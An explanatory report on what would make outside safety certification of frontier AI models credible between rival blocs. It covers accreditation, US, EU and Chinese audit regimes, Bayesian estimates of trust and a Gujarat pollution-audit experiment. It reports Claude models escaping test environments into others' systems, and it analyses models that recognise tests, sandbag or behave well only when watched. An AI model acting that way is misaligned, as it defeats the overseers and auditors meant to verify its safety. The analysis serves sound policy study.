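# What makes third-party certification of AI model safety credible across rival blocs

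## What a safety certificate claims and why a rival may doubt it

A safety certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Makers of electrical goods, ships and factory products have dealt with such certificates for generations. They are new in artificial intelligence, where discussion mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Few people have the skill to examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, and even fewer have the access. A certificate would let everyone else rely on a competent examiner's work.

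Most certificates go from a seller to a buyer, who disagree about little besides money. A certificate for a frontier model may have to go from one bloc to another. Blocs here are groups of states whose governments do not take a rival group's assurances on trust, and the United States and China are the most important case. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, governments already dislike depending on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. A certificate might replace both if the government reading it trusts the issuer.

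### From requirement to reliance

The certification of an electric kettle shows how the ordinary system works. A committee of engineers writes a requirement that limits how hot the handle may get and states what must happen when the kettle boils dry. A test laboratory takes a sample kettle, boils it dry, measures it and writes a report. A certifier compares the report with the requirement and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditor visits the laboratory and the certifier from time to time to check that they are competent. The people who rely on the result, such as customs officers, shopkeepers and kettle users, did not see the test.

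*Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), from the US Federal Communications Commission, describes the same links in the American rules for devices that emit radio waves. Laboratories measure the devices and report the results. Certification bodies review the reports, decide whether to certify the device, and send the test data to the commission. Accreditors reassess each laboratory at least every two years. The certification bodies must also test samples of product types they have already certified, because a maker can send a good specimen to the laboratory and sell worse ones.

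An audit examines a product or organisation against stated claims or requirements. Certification is the formal statement that may follow from an audit or a test. In accreditation, a higher body approves and checks certifiers and laboratories but does not examine the products themselves. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each side accepts certificates issued under the other's system. None of these is a promise of compensation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, written for a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces a note from the international vocabulary that describes a certifier's statement as conveying assurance but not creating a legal guarantee by itself.

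ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and has no user's interest in it. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls therefore counts as the first party. A regulator protecting the public counts as a second party because it represents users. If Washington tested a Chinese model for its own protection, that would be second-party work, even if the testing were scrupulous. The definition covers ties to the provider and the user but not a government's power over the certifier, so a laboratory could qualify as a third party and still take orders from a ministry.

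### How accreditors recognise each other

Accreditors check one another. Since 1 January 2026 their worldwide body has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), which took over the work of ILAC, for laboratories, and IAF, chiefly for certifiers. Under its recognition arrangement, accreditation bodies treat each other's programmes and competence as equivalent, which helps a certificate issued in one country gain acceptance in another (Global ACI, 2026).

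Membership of the arrangement depends on peer evaluation. In the Asia-Pacific region, evaluators from other accreditation bodies review a candidate's documents and procedures, then watch its assessors assess a facility (ANSI, *ACLASS and FQS Sign Asia-Pacific Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation Agreement for Inspection*, 2012). They return every four years. APAC, the current regional body, counts 63 of its 70 members as signatories. It does not recognize members that have not yet been evaluated or whose status it has suspended.

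American and Chinese accreditors both belong to these international arrangements. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), one of several American accreditors, lists itself as a signatory of the Global ACI arrangement in *International Recognition*. ILAC's directory and IAF's *Member Details* list the China National Accreditation Service for Conformity Assessment (CNAS) as a signatory of the two predecessor arrangements. The marks of those arrangements stay valid during the changeover, which ANAB expects to last until at least January 2029, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

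A kettle maker has a further shortcut, because certifiers in more than fifty countries accept one another's electrical safety tests. TÜV Rheinland's list of these countries includes both China and the United States. *Taking conformity assessment further* (IECEE, 2019) states the principle that a maker need test each type of product only once. *IECEE-CB Certification*, from China's certifier in the scheme, CQC, counts 54 member countries that recognise CQC's test certificates. Rival powers can therefore make good use of a common system of certificates for decades, though the members of this one have not had to ask whether a government would lie about a kettle's safety.

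### How certification fails without any foreign rival

Certificates go wrong often enough inside a single country, and three terms cover most of what happens.

Capture occurs when a certifier puts the interests of those it certifies, or of its home government, above the interests of those who rely on its certificates. For example, a laboratory might earn most of its income from one kettle maker. If a kettle fails the boil-dry test, an engineer who wants the contract renewed might repeat the test until a sample passes and report only that result.

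Audit shopping means choosing or changing certifiers to get a more favourable result. For example, an AI developer could ask three auditors how they would test its model's defences against hackers, then hire the one whose test the model already passes. All three auditors may be honest, but the developer's choice still biases the result.

A certificate may also reflect symbolic compliance, in which a company meets a standard on paper but barely changes its practice. For example, a standard might require every developer to appoint an officer who can halt a release. A company could appoint one, document the procedure and show it to the auditor, but schedule her reviews for the week after each launch, when it is too late to halt the release.

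*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI companies, raises all of these concerns. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also warns that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". These remedies mainly address commercial pressure. The paper also calls for freedom from political influence, but disclosing fees does little against a government, which doesn't need to pay auditors to influence them.

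### What a foreign rival doubts in addition

A rival government shares the doubts a certificate raises domestically and has others of its own, most obviously that the certifier may serve its home government. Accreditation does little to address this doubt, because accreditors assess competence. The FCC says in a footnote that accreditation bodies do not consider national security or related questions of trustworthiness, and its dealings with Chinese laboratories show the consequences of that omission.

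Under the American rules, a certification body must be in the United States or in a country that has a mutual recognition agreement with it. China has no such agreement, but its laboratories could still test products if one of three American accreditors had approved them. In 2025 they tested 82% of electronics under the programme, according to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC. That year the FCC began excluding laboratories that a foreign adversary owned, controlled or directed, and it counted a 10% stake as ownership or control. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to get it. The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that in October the commissioners voted to bar all Chinese laboratories from December 2028.

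The FCC excluded the 23 laboratories because of their ties to the Chinese state, so their exclusion is not proof that they lied. The October vote also rested partly on a trade complaint that China denies American laboratories equal treatment. Chi (2026), in *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic*, reported Chinese experts' view that the ban would disrupt supply chains and raise costs, including in the United States. The FCC pursues false testing separately, and in June it moved against a laboratory over test reports with copied-and-pasted results (FCC, 2026). The Chinese case shows that a finding of competence, even one made by American accreditors, counts for little once a government suspects the state behind the laboratory.

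A rival may accept that the test was honest but still doubt that the tested model is the one in use. An AI developer who wants to cheat only has to load a different file, whereas a kettle maker would have to retool a factory. Most users reach a frontier model through the developer's servers and cannot see which version they are using, or whether anyone has trained it further or removed a safeguard since the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies adjust their systems constantly, so even without bad faith, an accurate audit can mislead within days or weeks. They propose attaching explicit conditions to every finding and letting the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

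The last doubt is that inspection may be a cover for spying. Carr observed that test laboratories see confidential details of new devices, often months before the devices reach the market, and warned that the laboratories could steal intellectual property. The FCC's order offers little evidence of this. It cites an account of how quickly Chinese phone makers imitated a new Apple phone in 2018, but the phone was already on sale by then, and nothing in the account links the imitation to a test laboratory. Still, the fear is reasonable, and more so for AI than for phones. An auditor of the kind that Brundage and colleagues propose would see a model's internals, its training process and how the company divides its computing power, which is much the same information a competitor would want.

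### Putting numbers on the doubt

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a certificate should sway a doubtful reader. The figures that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose that before any test a rival thinks a model as likely to be safe as unsafe, a prior of 50%. Suppose that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 500 are safe and 475 of these pass; 500 are unsafe and 50 of these pass. A pass therefore comes from a safe model in 475 cases out of 525:

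confidence after a pass = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 90%

Now let the rival believe that there is a 30% chance that the certifier passes everything on its government's orders. A safe model then passes with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965, hardly more than before. An unsafe model passes with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, nearly four times the earlier figure. So:

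confidence after a pass = (0.50 × 0.965) / (0.50 × 0.965 + 0.50 × 0.37) ≈ 72%

The test and its result are the same. A better test wouldn't help much either. Even a perfect one, which every safe model passed and every unsafe model failed, would raise this rival's confidence only to 77%, because the rival would still suspect, with 30% probability, that an unsafe model would be certified whatever the test found. The table starts from the 72% and changes one number at a time.

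| Number in the calculation | Change | Design choice that could bring it about | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the certifier passes everything on orders | 30% to 5% | The rival helps to choose the certifier, or repeats some of the tests itself | 87% |
| Chance that an unsafe model passes an honest test | 10% to 2% | Deeper access; tests that the developer cannot foresee | 75% |
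| Chance that a safe model passes an honest test | 95% to 99% | Clearer requirements; a chance to correct the tester's mistakes | 73% |
| Prior belief that the model is safe | 50% to 70% | A public record of the developer's earlier models and incidents | 86% |

The prior has a large effect, but a certifier can do little about it, so the certifier's effort is most useful on the first row.

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass, because a certifier that passes everything would never issue one. Even a suspicious rival can therefore take a fail at face value, and its confidence that the model is safe should drop to about 5%. The fail also vindicates the certifier to some extent. An unbroken run of passes has the opposite effect. If the rival thinks half of all models are unsafe, three passes in a row should raise its suspicion of the certifier from 30% to about 75%. A certifier that has published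 some failures of domestic companies is therefore more believable abroad. These figures assume that a certifier obeying its government passes every model, but a cleverer government would let its certifier fail small companies and protect only the models that matter to it.

A developer could substitute a different model after the test. If there is a 20% chance that this has happened, and the replacement has only an even chance of being safe, the 72% falls to 68%. If the developer would only substitute an unsafe model, it falls to 58%. Repeated checks after release reduce the chance of substitution, and so might attestation, a cryptographically signed record from hardware or software that shows which program and model were run.

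The formula has no separate term for spying, but the risk of spying does its harm earlier, when the two sides agree on what an inspector may see. Suppose a developer's government fears theft and allows only shallow tests, so unsafe models pass 40% of the time. Then even a certifier the rival trusts completely can raise the rival's confidence to at most 70%, slightly less than the suspect certifier achieved with proper access. Deeper access would make the test more reliable, but it would also give the inspector more to steal.

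## External safety audits of frontier models in the United States, Europe and China

Nobody yet certifies a frontier model's safety the way laboratories and certifiers test and approve household appliances such as kettles. The partial substitutes available in December 2026 check different things. One outside examiner may check whether a company's own controls work, another whether a chatbot will repeat forbidden opinions, and another whether a model can help with a cyberattack. These audits also differ in who hires the examiner and who sees the result, which a suspicious foreign government would want to know first.

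### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without authorization.

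Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor therefore examines the controls directly and the model only indirectly. Suppose a company has software that should raise an alarm whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. The auditor could stage an escape attempt and see whether the alarm goes off. If it does, the auditor learns that the control works, but not how often the model tries to escape.

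The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will also announce a plan for technical safety controls by that day and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also have met by then.

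Most questions a foreign reader would ask about the audits remain open. The companies hire the auditors, and nothing in their published commitments lets anyone else approve the choice. The auditor's task has shifted from checking controls to monitoring model safety, which could be a much broader job or no real change. The reports go to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

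A company could comply with the accord by hiring a friendly consultancy on the last day of the year, asking it one narrow question and sharing the answer only with its own board. If the company also controlled the consultancy's work, this would not be a third-party audit under the ISO/IEC definition. Some signatories already work with serious outside testers and may well do much better than this minimum, but a reader in Beijing could not tell which companies had.

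### American law and draft law

In July, the governor of Illinois signed the first American law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of this size. The developers must also publish redacted reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The audits do not start until January 2028, and Congress may override the requirement before then.

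The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could hold a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit. For the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, the bill would also require an assessment of whether the framework is adequate. Without that assessment, a developer could pass the audit by complying with a weak framework.

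Only organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce could carry out these assessments. An applicant would submit its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it had found the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An assessor that sold easy passes would therefore risk its whole business, which strongly deters audit shopping. The weak point is the standard itself, which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor facing the loss of its licence could dispute that judgement for years.

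The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency and would preempt state laws that impose new auditing duties. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics had attacked the "aggressive auditing regime" of an earlier draft.

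In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take the developer's money, so long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk of catastrophe within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that they would need no licence and could certify themselves. He cites Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The payment rule would not prevent this, because auditors would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again. Stanciuc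 (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company will revise the draft, but the promised revision concerns the override of state laws.

The licence is clearly the better design for American readers, but it has a drawback abroad. The FRONTIER Act requires certifiers to be independent of the AI industry, but the official who grants and revokes the licence works for the American government. A Chinese reader who fears that the certifier passes models on Washington's orders would have more reason for that fear under the stricter bill.

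In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator funded by brokerage firms. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect even allies to hesitate over an arbiter that American industry funds. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments and keeping company money out of standard-setting. China would probably be harder to persuade than allies such as the EU and South Korea.

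### Europe's duty to look for an outside evaluator

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A signatory whose model could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, must have it tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by its own staff. Brundage and colleagues note that this duty continues after the model is on the market.

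The duty has two exceptions. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for twenty working days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, which makes the second exception easier to use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce is only a few hundred people worldwide, with perhaps fifteen to fifty at each of the best-known non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research.

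OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluation duty. Meta refused to sign, but has since agreed at the White House to accept an outside auditor. No Chinese developer had signed by January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act if it sells in Europe, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

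The Code is more specific than the American accord about the evaluator's task. The evaluator tests the model itself for defined risks, and the developer reports to a public authority, the EU's AI Office. But the developer still picks the evaluator and negotiates the contract, and the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that includes.

### Filing and testing in China

China's system is the only one of the three in which officials routinely vet models before they reach the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests its model and submits a report, and officials test the model with their own questions before they accept the filing.

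In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A model had to give acceptable answers to 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of them. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it was required to answer, so that it could not pass by refusing too often. Companies could do the testing themselves or hire an outside assessor. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

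Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. A filing is good evidence that a chatbot will avoid content the Chinese government objects to, but weak evidence about whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. The filing requirement also does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. The regulator is a second party, and it acts for the state as well as for users. The US government would have no reason to treat the regulator's approval as a safety certificate, and the Chinese government has not offered it as one.

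Dangerous capabilities come up more often in voluntary documents. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments drafted by a national industry alliance. The companies promised internal measures: to maintain safety teams, to attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, and to be more open about the models' limits. One developer, Zhipu, had also joined the international commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which mention consulting independent outside evaluators "as appropriate".

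Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, comes closest to the Western idea of an audit. Its 2025 risk management framework mentions third-party auditing, which Brundage and colleagues regard as exceptional in China. They could not tell whether such an audit would involve confidential information, and knew of no Chinese model that a third party had tested before release. They also describe obstacles that an invited foreign auditor would face. Chinese law requires companies to keep important data in the country unless the government approves its transfer, and American export controls and investment reviews restrict access in the other direction.

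Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone, including foreign governments, can download and test them. This reduces the need for a certificate of the models' abilities, but it doesn't help outsiders assess a developer's security, its unreleased models or how it decides what to release.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certified company

Organisations in both blocs can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation handles its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and the effects of its systems on people, keeps records, reviews the results and corrects its mistakes. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns every year.

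Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certifier that ANAB accredits. Accreditors' mutual recognition arrangements therefore cover the certificate, and a Chinese company can get an equivalent one from a Chinese certifier.

The certificate covers the developer's management system, not any particular model. For example, a developer's procedure might require a test for biological risks before each release, with a senior manager's signature on the result. The auditor would check the last three releases and find three test reports and three signatures. Even if the tests were weak and the manager accepted an alarming score, the company could keep its certificate as long as it followed its process and recorded the decision. The standard is useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone at the company is in charge of AI risk.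 Certification does not show that the company's models are safe, though an advertisement could easily give that impression.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits with the same favourable conclusion may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit supports and what deception it could detect. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

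| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
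| 2, moderate | A partial view of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; interviews with staff | Months at least | $1 million or more | Negligence; policies that staff do not follow; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal communications; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties |

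At level 1, the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. For instance, it repeats some of the company's own tests and compares statistical signatures of the audited model and the one customers are using, which partly addresses the concern that the two might be different models. By level 3, the auditor can pursue any line of inquiry, and somebody other than the company has to pay for the audit.

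In January 2026 only level 1 was in use. One of the earliest examples was METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would sabotage its work. METR saw the full text, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. A similar arrangement might let a company reassure foreign readers about secrets it will not show them. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be achieved by mid-2026 and level 3 perhaps by early 2027, given enough investment.

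The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An audit can be accurate about one model and still mislead readers about the company that made it. A developer typically runs many versions at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, and the public flagship is likely to be the best behaved. Connecting a model to a new tool or loosening a filter can matter as much as changing the model itself, because the model may then do things the auditor never saw. An audit that leaves out security also misses the risk that someone will steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards the auditor assessed.

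The stated limit of level 3 is that someone who believes the company would use every opportunity to deceive its auditors would still not rely on it where the stakes were very high. This is a problem for certification between rivals, because a rival government is likely to hold that belief. Only level 4 is meant to satisfy such a government, and Brundage and colleagues consider that level infeasible today.

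### Contracts, access and pay

Current practice falls short of these designs mainly because the company sets the terms. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators almost always negotiate a custom confidential contract, which sets the scope of the work and what the evaluator may publish. Outsiders rarely see these terms, so if the published results don't mention cyberattacks, a reader usually cannot tell whether the evaluator looked and found nothing or agreed not to look.

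Evaluators work under tighter constraints than the word "audit" suggests. They seldom get more than a few weeks with a model, and sometimes only days. They face low limits on the number of queries, and the company may update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results. Companies often decline to promise that they will not train on the test questions. An evaluator who accepts this may find next year that the model has been trained on those questions.

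Dependence on future access may do more harm than any single contract clause. An evaluator that wants to examine the next model has to stay on good terms with the developer, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this creates pressure to soften or omit findings. They infer this pressure from the structure of the contracts and document no case in which an evaluator gave in to it. The inference is persuasive, however, and a foreign government would draw it even without a documented case.

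Funding adds to the dependence, because philanthropists and the developers currently pay for most evaluations. Insurers could pay instead, or the industry could pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator or another independent body. Brundage and colleagues favour research on these options but do not recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how they perform. One of the few sources of evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

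*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, makes the companies' case for keeping control of external assessments. It argues that developers should choose the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. A model far below any dangerous threshold may need only a quick confirmation of the company's own tests, while one near the threshold may justify independent experiments. The field has few competent assessors and no settled methods, so requiring the same assessment for every model could occupy those assessors with harmless ones. Each additional person with access could also leak information, so the Forum would give assessors only the minimum necessary.

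Much of this is sensible if the purpose is to help a developer find its mistakes. The Forum reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often discover subtle errors, such as a scoring method with a hidden bias or a result that changes with the wording of a question. A company that wants to find these errors has good reason to choose a demanding assessor and to time the work well.

The argument for flexible assessment is much weaker if the purpose is to convince somebody who doubts the company. The developer decides which model is close enough to a threshold to deserve scrutiny, and a doubter would want that judgement checked too. The minimum information an assessor needs depends on the question, and a developer with something to hide would prefer a question that takes little information to answer. Flexible assessment can make models safer without making certificates more believable,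 and a rival government is interested in the certificate.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a household appliance, an AI model can recognize that it is being tested, and this may change how it behaves. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is a problem even for a well-paid auditor with full access. An auditor who observes the model only when it recognizes the test could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

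A tester could give a model a task that it can finish only by breaking into another company's server. If the model breaks in, it may be willing to attack real companies, or it may have treated the task as an exercise with an imaginary victim.

The tester could repeat the run and tell the model that the server belongs to a real company, but the result would be hard to interpret. The model might attack again because it didn't believe the tester, or hold back because it guessed that the tester was watching for an attack.

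Suppose the developer's next model leaves the server alone in most runs but remarks more often that it seems to be in a test. Training may have made it better behaved, or it may have become better at recognizing tests. Auditors cannot tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

The calculation in the previous section shows how much this matters. There, an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing an honest test. Suppose now that an unsafe model recognises the test half the time and then behaves perfectly, while a safe model behaves the same either way. The figures are again illustrative:

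chance that an unsafe model passes = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55%

confidence after a pass = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.55) ≈ 63%

For a reader who fully trusts the certifier, a pass used to raise confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 90%, but now raises it only to 63%. For a rival who sees a 30% chance that the certifier passes every model on orders, a pass used to raise confidence to 72% and now raises it to 58%. The certificate has become nearly useless to that rival, even though only the model has behaved dishonestly.

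A failed test is also somewhat harder to interpret. A model that attacks because it thinks the victim is imaginary might spare a real one, and its developer will certainly argue this in its defense.

Some tests are less reliable than others when a model suspects it is being tested. A separate filter that blocks dangerous requests works the same either way, so auditors can still check it in the ordinary way. Tests of ability are more vulnerable because a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Brundage and colleagues propose that, from level 2 upwards, auditors examine the model's internals for signs of this. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are the most vulnerable, because a deceptive model would behave well under observation. For these tests, an auditor would want records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect an examiner. Present contracts,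 which give auditors a few weeks of access before a release, seldom provide such records.

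## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues could only infer that AI evaluators are under pressure to soften their findings, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the same pressure on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports a two-year experiment in which half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors and the other half lost that choice.

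### Strict rules and cheap audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year, because inspections by the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, seemed not to be working. Each plant hired an audit firm, which sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons to measure what came out of the chimney and the drain. The firm reported to the plant and the board.

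The rules looked strict. Every team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the board recertified it every two years. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and a firm had to leave a client after three consecutive years. The board could decertify an auditor for a false report and void its reports on other plants. Proposals for AI audits rely heavily on similar rules, such as licences and waiting periods.

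Audit prices suggest that the rules achieved little. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Among plants under the old system, those that admitted paying for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required samples. In a report to one of their funders, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers add that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

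The board thought the reports were worthless and gave them only a formal review. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board ignored them. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the board, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new terms for 2009 and 2010. The other 240, the control group, continued as before.

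Each plant in the treatment group had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, which was enough for a proper audit and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same spot and by the same methods. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was, but the colleges came unannounced. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete for clients with the firms they were checking.

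In the second year an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

error = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged the water errors and the air errors separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

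To measure how accurate audits were under the old system, the researchers also needed true readings from the control plants. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise backchecks at a sample of these plants. The auditors there had no warning that their work might be checked, and the board did not see the results.

### What the backchecks found

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that range. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a narrow pass than to take a sample.

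The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows can be calculated from the others if auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
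| Chance that a reading over the limit passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | 66% | 92% |

The new terms cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old terms, a pass should have raised a reader's confidence that a plant complied only from 56% to 66%. Gujarat's auditors had let through 65% of violations without any government pressure, while the hypothetical certifier suspected of obeying its government would have let through 37% of unsafe models.

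Advance notice of audits is unlikely to explain much of the gap between audit and backcheck readings. Plants knew their audit dates, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the day and given an honest auditor a clean reading. (An AI model that can detect a test poses much the same problem.) But plants in the treatment group had the same notice, and the gap nearly closed for them. Clean-up days also would not explain why so many readings landed just under the limit.

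About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because they produced less water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the result, and capping their readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

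The number of plants within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour where the board was likely to act on them.

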